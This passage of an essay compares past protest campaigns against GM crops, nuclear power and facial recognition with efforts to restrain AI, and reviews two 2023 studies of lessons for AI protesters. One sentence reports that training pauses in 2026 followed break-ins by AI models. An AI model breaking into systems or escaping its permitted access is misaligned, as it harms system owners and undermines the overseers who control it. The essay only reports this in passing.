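The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the public could pressure somebody with the power to refuse the product. A supermarket could drop an ingredient, and five governments could block an approval. Opponents of data centers have likewise been able to pressure the local officials who issue permits. Americans who wanted a federal privacy law had nobody comparable to pressure, because nothing would change unless Congress passed one.

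Substitutes made it easier to give way, but they could also make the concession less meaningful. European shoppers hardly noticed when GM ingredients disappeared. When Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to the police, they could use another company's software and carry on much as before.

Political allies helped concessions to public concern last. Germany's nuclear phase-out survived the 2022 rise in energy prices because the Greens were in government, and the final closures were delayed by only a few months. The councils that restricted facial recognition had promised much less to any organised group of voters, and some changed their minds when crime became the larger worry.

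### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Germany could close its reactors without any other country's agreement. Only the governments of the countries where frontier developers work, chiefly the United States and China, can directly order them to stop training a model. Other governments can block a model's sale in their own countries, as European governments did with GM crops, but the developer can keep improving it at home. Because there are so few frontier developers, they are easier to identify and criticise, but restraining one also restrains a large part of a country's national industry.

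Governments think that restricting AI would put them at a military disadvantage, a worry they rarely had about GM maize. The argument appeals even to officials who take AI's dangers seriously. Still, strategic value doesn't always determine whether a country pursues a technology. Sweden could have built nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally gave up its programme in 1968, after public opinion and much of the governing party had turned against it. But the programme was also expensive, and Swedish leaders doubted that a small arsenal would make the country safer, a conclusion American leaders have not reached about AI.

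The other large difference is that people use AI heavily in everyday life. Shoppers got little from GM soya, and electricity from a wind farm works just like electricity from a reactor, but many of ChatGPT's regular users would notice if it disappeared. They can switch to a competitor's chatbot, which makes it easier to boycott one company, but advanced AI as a whole has no close substitute.

This matters less for a pause in training than for a ban. Europe's moratorium stopped new approvals, but GM soya that was already approved kept arriving, so the people who depended on it lost very little. A pause on more powerful models could likewise leave existing chatbots in place. It would mainly hurt developers, their investors and people waiting for benefits such as new medicines.

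### What studies of past protests concluded about AI

In 2023 a researcher who had taken part in AI protests wrote two studies of what AI protesters could learn from earlier campaigns. One covered GM crops and drew on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. The other compared six technologies, including nuclear weapons, fossil fuels and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, based on two to five hours of research on each.

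The second study estimated that protests added 30 to 50 percentage points to the chance of Europe's moratorium on GM crops, 20 to 40 points to the chance of President Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control, and 10 to 30 points to the chance of Germany's nuclear exit. An increase of 30 points could mean, for example, that protests raised the chance of a moratorium from 40% to 70%. These estimates are one person's judgement, but they are consistent with the view that Germany would probably have closed its reactors anyway.

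The researcher corrected the definition of the estimates after a reader found a mistake in it. The original version subtracted the chance of success without protests from 100%, as though protests had made success certain. But a campaign that succeeded may still have been unlikely to succeed. If a campaign raised the chance of a ban from 20% to 30% and the ban passed, the campaign added 10 points, but the original method would have credited it with 80.

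The studies concluded that protests can overcome strong commercial and military interests, but that a pause in AI development was unlikely in the short term because almost no politicians in power supported one. They predicted that boycotts would not stop development, since AI companies were not training models for immediate profit, but that public pressure might win narrower safety policies. They recommended that campaigners talk about injustice more than probabilities of extinction, look for allies such as artists, and organise before a major event draws attention to the issue.

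Several of these expectations have held up. OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract under public criticism but did not stop building models, and the training pauses of 2026 followed break-ins by AI models rather than protest marches. The studies' prediction that restrictions on frontier models were unlikely to spread among American states was less accurate. California, New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, although none limits how powerful a model may be.

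Lower political spending by AI companies is also no longer a reason for optimism. The GM study judged that the biotechnology industry had outspent AI companies on lobbying, with more than $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. AI super PACs spent more than half that amount on the 2026 congressional races alone, not counting lobbying.

The greatest weakness of these studies is that the researcher looked for technologies that had been restrained and where protests might have helped. That leaves out in vitro fertilisation in the 1970s and mobile phone masts around 2000, which spread despite opposition. One critic thought AI had more in common with the railways, which also promised enormous profits and which governments considered essential to national strength.

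Hindsight can also hide protesters' successes, because if they stop a technology early, people may later assume it would never have worked. The US Senate ended funding for a supersonic airliner in 1971 after environmental groups campaigned against it, but few people now remember this as a victory for protesters because the aircraft also had severe technical problems and rising costs.

Nuclear power, GM crops, facial recognition and social media are also famous cases. A fairer test would take every technology that most people in a country opposed in a given year, regardless of what happened next, and count how many the government had restricted ten years later. Researchers would need old polls on products that hardly anyone now remembers, and pollsters seldom asked about a technology before it became controversial.
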